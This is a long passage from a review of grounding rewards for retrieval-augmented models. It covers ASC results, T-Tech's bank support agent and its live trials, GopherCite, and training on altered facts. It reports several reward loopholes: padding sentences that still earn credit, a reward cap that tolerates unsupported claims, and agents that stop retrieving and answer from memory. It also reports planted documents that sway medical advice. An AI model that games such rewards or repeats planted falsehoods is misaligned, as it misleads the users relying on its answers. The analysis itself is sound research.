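ASC doesn't test relevance either, and the proof doesn't limit the number of sentences. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B gave the tax rules correctly, then added a sentence on how the lottery pays out its jackpots. The passage supports that sentence, so it would earn credit, much like the padding that Meta's relevance judge was meant to prevent.

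### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two sets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each sentence the models had written themselves. The table gives averages over the five sets before and after ASC training.

| Model | Self-written sentences without support | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied |
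|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% |

The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38 percent. Empty sentences and refusals also became rarer in every combination.

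Pham and colleagues claim that only ASC lowers the error rate and adds supported sentences in every combination. The other methods also lowered the error rate, and on three of the four models, the plain sentence-level reward had a lower average error rate than ASC (for example, 14.7 against 16.1 percent for Llama-3.2-3B). Pham and colleagues discount such a result if the model's copying, empty sentences or refusals rose by more than three points, or if its answers became more than 15 percent shorter. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. If the allowance is ten points instead of three, ASC has the lowest in only eight, so its lead depends on how much extra copying one accepts.

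The gain in supported self-written sentences is clearer, with a median of 46 percent, whereas the sentence-level reward hardly changed their number. But part of this gain is material that the model would otherwise have copied. On the three sets with reference answers, coverage (the share of the reference's key points that an answer contains) rose only from 45.0 to 46.8 percent, so the amount of relevant information grew by far less than 46 percent.

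Two checkers not used in training largely confirm the improvement. After ASC training, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 classified a larger share of self-written sentences as supported in all 20 combinations, and AlignScore did so in 19. The rates differ widely between checkers. For the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, Gemma rejected 6 percent of self-written sentences, AlignScore about 10 percent and MiniCheck-Flan-T5 about 29 percent.

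Two human annotators also checked self-written sentences from Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one random sentence from before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. They judged 33.2 percent unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's labels gave a reduction of 38 percent for the same model and question set.

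Two language models also compared whole answers. The win rates below are against the untrained model, so 50 percent means no preference.

| Training | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| KL and copy penalties | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Sentence-level reward | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| ASC | 51.0% | 49.1% |

ASC made the answers more reliable without making them worse overall, though the judges saw little difference between it and the sentence-level reward. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties, a split that could easily arise by chance.

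Changing one part of ASC at a time shows what each part contributes. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33 percent of its words instead of 22. Without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. With the same credits but a single advantage for the whole answer, it copied only slightly more, though its error rate rose on four of the five sets. Most of the reduction in copying therefore comes from changing what earns credit, while the sentence-level advantage mainly makes the self-written sentences more accurate.

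The main drawback is that the models often failed to refuse when they should have. ASC gives no reward for a refusal, so it discourages refusing even when the passages lack the answer. The ASC models usually answered questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. Gemma rated the refusals higher overall, and ASC's win rate on these questions was only 32 percent. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, which GRACE already has in another form.

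### When readers want the exact words

In law and medicine, rewording can change the meaning, and readers often need to check a claim quickly. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people rate answers that ranged from search-engine snippets to free composition. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200 percent as the answers moved away from the sources' wording, but checking a sentence took up to three times as long. Just paraphrasing the quotations added more than 40 percent to the checking time. Worledge and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, most of whom preferred search engines to chatbots for high-stakes questions.

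Like Pham and colleagues, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, start from the fact that models which copy more from RAGTruth's passages hallucinate less, but they treat copying as the remedy and train models to do more of it. For each of 365 questions, they generate ordinary answers and answers built largely from the passage's own sentences. They filter these for support, relevance and fluency, then use DPO to train models to prefer the best of the copied answers.

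They tested the models on FaithEval, where each passage contradicts a well-known fact and the model has to answer as the passage does. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8 percent with their method and 80.2 percent with the best rival method. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, although none of those were in the test. On ConFiQA, a similar test that it had not trained on, the model was more accurate than every rival except Context-DPO, which had trained on ConFiQA.

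Copying was only part of the reason. Long and colleagues had also added the correct final answer to each preferred response and wrong answers to some of the other responses. Without these added answers, accuracy often fell almost to the untrained model's level.

The benefit also depends on whether the passage contains a sentence that settles the question. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.9 percent where experts readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9 to 51.3 percent where they had to negotiate. Copying without selection doesn't help. CoCoLex, a method for generating legal text, copied about 99 percent of its words in tests, yet only 18 percent of its FaithEval responses contained the right answer.

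Pham and colleagues say that an ordinary support reward already provides verbatim quotation for applications that need it, but their own results make this doubtful, because plain GRPO produced 14-word fragments that often left out the answer. A useful quotation must be relevant and recognizable as a quotation. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for research papers that can return only exact excerpts, so it cannot invent text. It still has to find the right excerpt, and the paper's best model scored only 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the words human annotators had chosen.

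An exact quotation may also support only part of the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. For GPT-5.4, the fully supported share was 75.6 percent. Most of the remaining claims had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, Claude's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 percent.

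## A customer-support agent trained on verified claims

Some grounding rewards compare a model's answer with a reference answer written by a person, who may have used information the model is never given. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe this problem at T-Tech, where they trained an agent to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral programme. The agent now serves real customers, and they also tested it in randomised trials, which few studies of grounding rewards have done.

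### Accurate replies that a model cannot check

Only 74.8 percent of the factual claims in past replies by the bank's human operators were fully supported by the documents and customer records available to the agent, so the replies were less suitable for training than they had looked. Stoianov and colleagues measured this by splitting 2,760 replies into 8,680 claims and checking each one. About half of the claims without full support depended on customer data that the agent's tools did not return or returned incompletely, and the others depended on undocumented facts or service rules. Most of the unsupported claims were probably true, since a manual review found operator mistakes in no more than about 5 percent of the examples inspected.

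Suppose an operator sees on an internal screen that a bonus is due on Friday and tells the customer so. A model trained to imitate that reply cannot see the screen, so it learns to name a day without knowing the right one. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates the same problem with an expert who knows which of several doors hides the best reward and opens it immediately. A student who cannot see behind the doors learns only the average of the expert's choices, and so opens a door at random.

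*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for language models trained to match a better-informed teacher's probabilities. If half the bonuses were due on Monday and half on Friday, the best imitator would name each day half the time. It would sound as certain as the operator but be wrong in half its replies. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), extra information is safe to use in training if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see later, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it.

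The same problem arose in an older task, turning tables into sentences. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found that 62 percent of the reference sentences in WikiBio, a set of Wikipedia biographies, contained information missing from the accompanying table. One reference calls Michael Dahlquist a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table names no band. BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, gave 0.79 to a sentence that put Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead and 0.73 to one that correctly said "a drummer from Seattle". The paper's own score, PARENT, measures how well a sentence covers only the parts of the reference that the table supports, and it ranked the correct sentence higher. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel,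 Soulier and colleagues, 2020) then used PARENT as a training reward, with small gains in both precision and recall.

### Turning replies into coverage targets

T-Tech's method applies this idea to individual claims. A checking agent called Walker, built on GPT-5.2, extracts the claims from an operator's reply, looks for evidence, and labels each claim supported, partially supported or not found. Editors and developers then use the unresolved claims to find gaps in the knowledge base and the agent's tools. For example, Walker found no source for an operator's claim that a status update takes up to 96 hours, and an editor added the rule. Additions like this grew the knowledge base from about 34,000 to 47,000 tokens. Claims that still lack full support don't count towards the reward.

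Walker's developers designed it to flag too many claims because they preferred false alarms to missed gaps. On 100 test examples, it found 90 percent of the real gaps, but only 66 percent of its flags were correct. If those rates hold for all 8,680 claims, about 18 percent lacked support in the agent's sources, not 25 percent.

The agent itself is Qwen3.6-27B, trained with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. It has seven tools for looking up documents and customer records, none of which can change anything. After its searches it can answer, ask a question, hand the customer to an operator, or leave the referral topic. The reward uses two main scores, both assigned by a language model:

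- Precision, p, measures how well the claims in an answer are supported by evidence the agent retrieved in that conversation.
- Coverage, c, measures how fully the answer includes the operator's claims.

An agent that recalls a rule from training without looking it up can therefore lose precision even if the rule is in the knowledge base.

### Precision, coverage or both

Stoianov and colleagues compared several rewards on 500 conversations that the bank's previous bot had passed to an operator. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged answers that contained unsupported claims, distorted or contradicted the evidence, or broke a response rule, such as revealing the inviter's bonus to the invited friend. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers with any of these flags, so it also includes some fully grounded answers. Intent match is the share of responses that address what the customer needs. F₁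 is VeriScore's formula, 2pc/(p+c), with coverage (c) in place of recall.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F₁ with all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
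| F₁ with verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding coverage alone made the agent less reliable than it was before training, even when only verified claims counted. This reward encourages the agent to include the operator's facts but does not penalize it for adding other claims. Rewarding precision alone had the opposite effect, much as it did in open-ended writing, and produced cautious replies that often missed the point of the request.

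The two F₁ rewards differ in whether coverage counts all of the operator's claims or only those the agent can verify. Suppose an operator made four claims and the agent can verify three. If coverage counts all four, an answer with only the three verified claims has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.75, while an answer that repeats all four has a precision of 0.75 and a coverage of 1. Both have an F₁ of 0.86, so this reward doesn't penalize repeating the unverifiable claim. If coverage counts only verified claims, the first answer scores 1 and the second still scores 0.86.

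In training, verifying the reference lowered the hallucination rate by 6.6 points. Adding precision to coverage, so that the agent's own claims were checked, had lowered it by more than 40. Verifying the reference also lowered intent match by 4.3 points, perhaps because some of the discarded claims were what the customer wanted to know.

### A bonus for looking things up

Agents trained with F₁ nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns, rather like the outcome-only medical agent that Chen and colleagues trained. Stoianov and colleagues therefore added a retrieval bonus of 0.2pq, where q is the share of the relevant document sections that the agent found. They capped the total at 1:

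$$R = \min\left(1,\; F_1(p,c) + 0.2\,p\,q\right)$$

The bonus lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5 to 26.7 percent. The agent also answered 70.0 percent of conversations in text, down from 81.2 percent, so it may have improved partly by avoiding difficult questions. Doubling the bonus's weight to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7 percent.

Stoianov and colleagues suggest that the cap explains this. For example, if an agent finds every relevant section and its answer has precision and coverage of 0.8, F₁ is also 0.8. At the lower weight, the bonus is 0.16 and the reward is 0.96, which leaves a small incentive to improve. At the higher weight, the bonus is 0.32 and the cap reduces the total from 1.12 to 1, so the agent gets the highest possible reward even though a fifth of its claims lack support.

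The lower weight only raises the precision at which the reward reaches its cap. When precision and coverage are equal and retrieval is complete, that precision is 0.71 with a weight of 0.4 and 0.83 with a weight of 0.2. The explanation fits the results, but Stoianov and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by removing the cap.

Bonuses for retrieving the right text have had mixed results in other search agents. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a bonus to wrong answers when the retrieved text contained the right one. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as five points, and barely changed in the other. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had more success with a bonus for finding the passages needed to answer the training questions.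 The average answer score rose from 51.3 to 52.6 when the bonus counted towards the whole search, and to 54.3 when it applied only to the query that found the passage.

However, Huang and colleagues' agent improved mainly by finding more evidence. When both agents had found the same share of the required evidence, its answers were not consistently better than the outcome-only agent's. *Search-G1* adds that rewarding reliance on evidence alone can encourage unnecessary searches.

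Finding evidence was not the main difficulty for T-Tech's final agent either. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced its search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations that needed them, its hallucination rate fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent.

### The final reward

The deployed agent's reward for a text answer is

$$R = \min\left(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c_{\text{eff}}) + 0.2\,p\,q\right)\, w_{\text{rule}}\, w_{\text{traj}}$$

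The first term replaces F₁ and gives precision more weight. Under F₁, an answer that covers none of the operator's verified claims earns nothing, even if its claims are true. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.05 under F₁ but 0.22 under the new formula. A fully grounded answer with no coverage now earns 0.3.

The adjusted coverage, c_eff, is the coverage of verified claims, capped at a score for how well the answer meets the customer's need. An answer full of verified facts therefore earns little coverage credit if it responds to the wrong question.

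The factor w_rule falls from 1 towards 0.4 as an answer breaks more rules. Stoianov and colleagues drew up the ten rules, weighted between 0.1 and 0.5, from the complaints of support-quality assessors who had reviewed 674 of an earlier agent's answers. Missing the customer's need adds a smaller penalty. The last factor, w_traj, lowers the reward when the output is malformed or the agent uses more than 5,000 tokens.

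Suppose an answer has a precision of 0.9 and an adjusted coverage of 0.8, and the agent found all the relevant sections. The reward before penalties is 0.774 + 0.18, or 0.954. If the answer also reveals a bonus that the customer should not know about, a violation with a weight of 0.5, w_rule is 0.7 and the reward drops to 0.67.

The final formula keeps the cap. An answer with full coverage and retrieval reaches the cap at a precision of 0.83, so one claim in six can still be unsupported without lowering the reward. This affects at most half of the training conversations, because the others require no document search and earn no bonus.

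| Reward, in order of development | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ with retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| With a general penalty for breaking rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| With the precision-weighted formula | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| With the ten checks and intent penalty | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| With trajectory penalties (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

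The rule penalty lowered the hallucination rate the most, but the judge counts broken rules as hallucinations. The precision-weighted formula is better evidence that grounding improved, because it lowered the rate by almost five points while the rule penalty stayed the same.

### Comparison with supervised training

Stoianov and colleagues also trained the same base model by imitation. For one version, they first rewrote the operators' replies to remove unsupported claims. Another learned from GPT-5.5's searches and answers, after a judge removed the trajectories with flagged answers. In the GPT-5.5 row below, GPT-5.5 also criticised and revised its own drafts.

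| Model | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Imitating rewritten operator replies | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| Imitating GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Final GRPO agent | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The GRPO agent answered far more often than the model that imitated GPT-5.5. Per 100 conversations, the two gave about the same number of flagged answers (7.6 and 8.2), but the GRPO agent gave 81 unflagged answers, compared with 52 from the other model. Its advantage held on 500 later conversations and under three other judge models, though the rates varied widely. Kimi K3, for example, flagged 1.5 percent of the GRPO agent's answers and 4.5 percent of the other model's.

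The poor result for rewritten replies suggests that deleting unsupported claims can remove the useful part of an answer. Stoianov and colleagues did not report training on the original replies, so they did not directly test how much hallucination imitating them would cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the food-delivery company Meituan, offers some related evidence. It describes a support model trained on records of an existing agent's work. The model produced more confirmed failures than the untrained base model, although it completed more simulated cases.

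The mix of errors changed too. The judge found outside knowledge in 6.0 percent of the GPT-5.5 imitator's answers and 0.8 percent of the GRPO agent's. Distortions of the evidence fell much less, from 10.2 to 8.0 percent. In an example of distortion from Stoianov and colleagues, an agent reads that a status changes within 96 hours and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

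The main drawback is that intent match fell from 89.0 percent for the untrained model to 71.5 percent after training. This may be partly because of how the reward treats handovers. A handover earns credit only under narrow conditions, and it earns less if another response in the same group is a text answer with a better score. GPT-5.5 without self-criticism handed over or left the referral topic in 23 percent of conversations, while the GRPO agent did something other than answer in only 11 percent, so some customers who needed an operator probably got an answer instead.

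### Trials with live customers

The first trial randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five systems over nine days. The existing bot followed a hand-written dialogue tree. Professional assessors checked 800 conversations from each trained model for critical errors, without knowing which system they were reviewing.

| System | Closed without an operator | Change in operator time per customer | Critical errors |
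|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Imitating GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO with style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final GRPO agent | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The assessors also found unsupported factual claims in 5.0 percent of the GPT-5.5 imitator's answers and 0.6 percent of the final GRPO agent's. This is the strongest evidence that the training improved grounding, because people reviewed live conversations and both agents started from the same base model. The trial cannot separate the effect of the grounding reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, because it included no agent trained with an outcome-only reward.

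A second trial compared the final agent with the existing bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The agent closed 80.8 percent of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the bot, and operator time per customer was 30.4 percent lower. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7 percent of 722 reviewed segments, below the company's limit of 5 percent. They found errors of any kind in 9.3 percent of the agent's reviewed interactions and 25.9 percent of the bot's.

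Most of the 17.5-point gain probably came from replacing a dialogue tree with a language model that could use tools. In the first trial, GPT-5.5 achieved a slightly larger gain with no training on T-Tech's data. The final agent closed only 2.2 points more conversations than the model that imitated GPT-5.5, and the reward's clearer benefit was in reducing errors.

A conversation may close with the problem unsolved because the customer gave up. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent, which suggests that customers giving up did not explain the gain. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent (4.38 against 4.45), but the difference was not statistically significant. In four weeks of monitoring after deployment, average satisfaction was about 4.1, although the mix of customers may have changed.

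### A better imitation of operators that did worse live

The style reward was meant to make answers more helpful by having them resemble operators' replies. Stoianov and colleagues wrote templates for 15 common situations and replaced coverage in F₁ with a score weighted 70 percent for matching the template and 30 percent for meeting the customer's need. In offline comparisons guided by the templates, a judge preferred the resulting answers to the final agent's in 74.2 percent of non-tied votes. The judge had agreed reasonably well with human annotators on 1,500 other pairs. Intent match was also slightly higher, at 72.4 percent.

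With live customers, the style-trained agent's closure rate was almost six points lower than the final agent's, and it saved much less operator time. An agent's resemblance to a good operator evidently did not reliably predict whether customers would still need one. The result does not show that the style score caused the harm, because this agent's reward also used the older F₁ formula and lacked the ten checks. The agent's offline hallucination rate was 23.5 percent, so a developer who looked at all the measures would have had reason to doubt it.

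### Beyond one referral programme

Grounding was unusually manageable in T-Tech's setting because the whole knowledge base fits in a single prompt, the agent works in one language, and it cannot issue refunds or change accounts. Staff could also ask colleagues for a missing rule and write it down. A company whose rules change daily would have to keep repeating that work, and five weeks of monitoring is a short test of whether the agent keeps up with changing rules.

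*Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports live results from a broader Tencent service that answers advertisers' questions. Its reward combines faithfulness, style, safety and valid web addresses. The faithfulness score compares an answer with a reference answer, not with the retrieved evidence, so it could reward the unverifiable claims that T-Tech filters out. The address check does use evidence, accepting an address if it appears in the retrieved text, or if it works and is on an approved list.

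In a two-week randomised trial, invented addresses fell from 0.0041 to 0.0003 percent, and the share of answers that users disliked fell from 0.26 to 0.14 percent. The new system also had a different model and better retrieval, so the trial did not isolate the reward's effect. In an offline test with the same retrieval, human experts found hallucinations in 0.47 percent of answers after supervised training and 0.13 percent after reinforcement learning.

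## Answers supported by a source that is wrong

T-Tech's own staff maintained its knowledge base, so they could fill the gaps in it. A model that answers from the open web depends on pages that perhaps nobody has checked, and a grounding reward gives it full credit for repeating their mistakes. DeepMind ran into this problem in 2022 with GopherCite, one of the first language models trained with reinforcement learning to support its answers with quotations.

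### GopherCite and its raters

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes a short answer followed by a quotation, which the software restricts to text that appears on the page. OpenAI had published a similar system a few months earlier in *WebGPT* (2021). WebGPT learned to write its own search queries over several rounds, starting from human demonstrations, while GopherCite started from examples that Gopher had written and people had approved.

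People also judged whether the answers were supported. Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation. They marked an answer plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Their instructions were to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Finally, they chose the answer they preferred.

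Menick and colleagues then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would find an answer both plausible and supported. The model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect quotations taken out of context. The researchers used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 sampled answers.

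The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible, for 115 factual questions from NaturalQuestions and 121 requests for explanations from the Reddit forum ELI5.

| System | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
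| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (NaturalQuestions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answers and evidence | 83.5% | – |

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer on both sets. But with 64 answers to choose from, the supervised model did better on the factual questions, possibly because reinforcement learning had made the sampled answers less varied.

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best answer scored below a chosen threshold. When it declined 30 percent of the questions, more than 90 percent of its remaining answers on NaturalQuestions and more than 80 percent on ELI5 were supported and plausible.

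### Supported and untrue

Results were much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Menick and colleagues took the best of 16 samples from the supervised model for each question and had people evaluate these answers in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3 percent of the answers supported and plausible. Raters who compared the answers, without the quotations, to the benchmark's lists of right and wrong answers judged only 22.4 percent truthful. The difference means that at least 36.9 percent of the answers were judged supported and plausible but not truthful.

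When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The page was accurate, but GopherCite presented the slogan as fact. Raters accepted the answer despite their instructions, and their comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true.

Better raters would solve only part of this problem, because a requirement to quote favours published falsehoods over truths too obvious to publish. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a model that must quote has no evidence for the true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer a question about how much of the brain people use, because it found an article debunking the 10 percent myth.

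GopherCite also treated every page Google returned as reliable. Menick and colleagues thought a list of approved sources would be inadequate because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

A grounding reward makes a model's answers only as reliable as their sources. If a model always follows its passages, and 80 percent of them lead to the right answer, the model will be right 80 percent of the time, even if it could have answered every question correctly from memory. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) makes the same point about health questions, where a planted document can change the medical advice a model gives.

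### False, conflicting and misplaced sources

Sources can mislead in several ways. Suppose again that a healthy older person asks whether daily aspirin prevents a first stroke:

| What the search returns | An answer that could pass a support check |
|---|---|
| A page falsely claiming that aspirin halved first strokes in a trial | "Yes, it halves the risk." |
| That page and the real trial report | "Yes" or "no", depending on the page cited |
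| An accurate study of patients who have already had a stroke | "Yes, aspirin prevents strokes." |
| An old guideline that doctors no longer follow | "Yes, doctors recommend it." |

False pages do the most obvious harm. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, collected Reddit posts with real factual mistakes and wrote multiple-choice questions that the posts would lead a reader to get wrong. *TrustRAG* (2025) reports that ordinary retrieval-augmented generation answered only 27.3 percent of these questions correctly.

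When documents disagree, a checker that keeps only the strongest match, like the one in EvidenceRL, can pass contradictory answers. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. For instance, if one page is outdated, the model should give the newer answer, but if the question is genuinely disputed, it should describe both views.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains no errors. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested models on a Chinese pharmacists' exam with irrelevant passages added to the questions. Accuracy fell from 64.5 to 62.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43.3 to 39.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A checker can detect an irrelevant passage by comparing it with the question, but it needs information from elsewhere to detect a false or outdated page.

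### Training on altered facts

Models also make the opposite mistake, ignoring a good document because it contradicts their parametric memory. Several groups have tried to correct this by training models with rewards for following the supplied text. They use passages with altered facts because, when a passage agrees with the model's memory, a correct answer could have come from either.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) took facts about well-known subjects from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then replaced key names with others of the same type. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. DPO training uses "Željko Komšić" as the preferred answer and "Charles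 III" as the rejected one.

Bi and colleagues reported how often each model gave the altered answer and how often it gave the true one. These are the results for the simplest questions in their test, ConFiQA, before and after training:

| Model | Altered answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 25.6% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 44.3% → 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 40.5% → 11.0% |
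| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 43.3% → 11.6% |

Training removed between 71 and 87 percent of the true answers that the models had given despite a false passage. Bi and colleagues count this fall as a success, but for a user who wants to know the truth, it is a direct measure of harm. Training the models to reject the true answers seems to have been essential, since ordinary fine-tuning on the altered answers alone barely changed the results.

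The training may also have made models less likely to point out a conflict. On a version of NaturalQuestions with altered passages, 60.7 percent of Llama-3-8B's responses before training contained the altered answer and 69.5 percent contained the true one, so at least 30 percent contained both. Some of these may have been muddled, but others may have included a warning that the passage was wrong. After training, only 8.5 percent of responses contained the true answer.

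Bi and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm factual accuracy, because scores on TruthfulQA changed by about two points at most. But they ran that test without any passages, so it shows that the models retained the facts, but not that they would use them when a document was false.

CANOE, the method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trains a model on 10,000 questions, each with one of four kinds of context: a passage that states the answer, several facts that the model has to combine, a shuffled mixture of passages on different subjects, or a passage with an altered fact. The model writes a long answer and then a short one. The short answer earns a point if it matches the reference answer, which is false when the passage has been altered. The long answer earns a point if the model can use it to produce the reference answer without the original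 passage. Correct formatting earns a third point.

Llama-3-8B's score on FaithEval, which counts the answer in the false passage as correct, rose from 52.0 to 74.6 percent. At the higher score, the model could have given the true answer to at most 25.4 percent of the questions. Replacing the altered facts in the training data with ordinary ones lowered the model's average score on short-answer tasks from 73.1 to 67.8 percent.

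CANOE also helped with ordinary search results. Across four sets of open questions, where the retrieved passages were often noisy and sometimes lacked the answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.8 to 51.7 percent. Relying more on the text can evidently improve accuracy when most of the text is correct. But the CANOE study, like that of Bi and colleagues, tested factual knowledge only without passages. Neither study measured the trained models' accuracy on realistic pages with planted misinformation, so Context-DPO's falling rate of true answers is the closest available measure of the damage.

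Two 2026 papers continued in this direction. *Faithfulness-QA* provides 99,094 training examples with swapped names. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* adds a reward for faithfulness to a reward for correct answers, and trains on data unrelated to FaithEval. This substantially raised the FaithEval score and slightly lowered accuracy on the original task. Here too, a higher FaithEval score means the model repeated more false claims.

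### When the text should win

For many tasks, a model should follow its source even if the source is wrong, because the user is asking what the document contains. If a contract sets a notice period of 90 days, a summary that substitutes the usual 30 is wrong. The model should also follow the source when summarising an article the reader disagrees with or answering from a company's private records.

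*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that alignment training, which teaches models to be safe and helpful, can make them silently override the text they were supposed to work from. Retraining on 1,119 pairs of answers reduced the problem. Afterwards, the models were faithful to 97.4 percent of texts that confirmed their leanings and 86.7 percent of texts that opposed them. Removing safety data from the training also improved faithfulness, but made the models considerably less aligned.

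Language models may need less training than they once did to stay faithful to a source that contradicts what they know. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn structured data into sentences in four languages. A judge model rated the outputs for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and those based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data. The researchers had expected a larger gap, and found that a poorly chosen judge would have exaggerated it.

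An open question is different because the user wants to know about the world, and the document is only a means to that. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) tested an instruction telling models to trust their passages completely. On general questions, the instruction helped little when the passages were reliable and did significant harm when someone had planted false ones. The experiment used prompts, not training, but it suggests that models already follow good passages well enough that making them more trusting brings more risk than benefit.

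A model should weigh a passage against its own knowledge, which Huang and colleagues call situated faithfulness. They pair each question with one true and one false passage, so a model that always follows the text can score at most 50 percent. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly from memory could reach 80 percent by using every true passage and relying on memory whenever the passage is false. Warning GPT-4o that the passage might be wrong, and having it compare the evidence with its own answer, raised its score by up to 24.2 points over ordinary prompting.

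### Rewarding the true answer

Training can aim at the same behaviour by scoring answers against the truth. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* uses an equal mix of ConFiQA's altered passages and accurate ones, but rewards the factually correct answer. In effect, it rewards "Charles III" where Context-DPO rewards "Željko Komšić".

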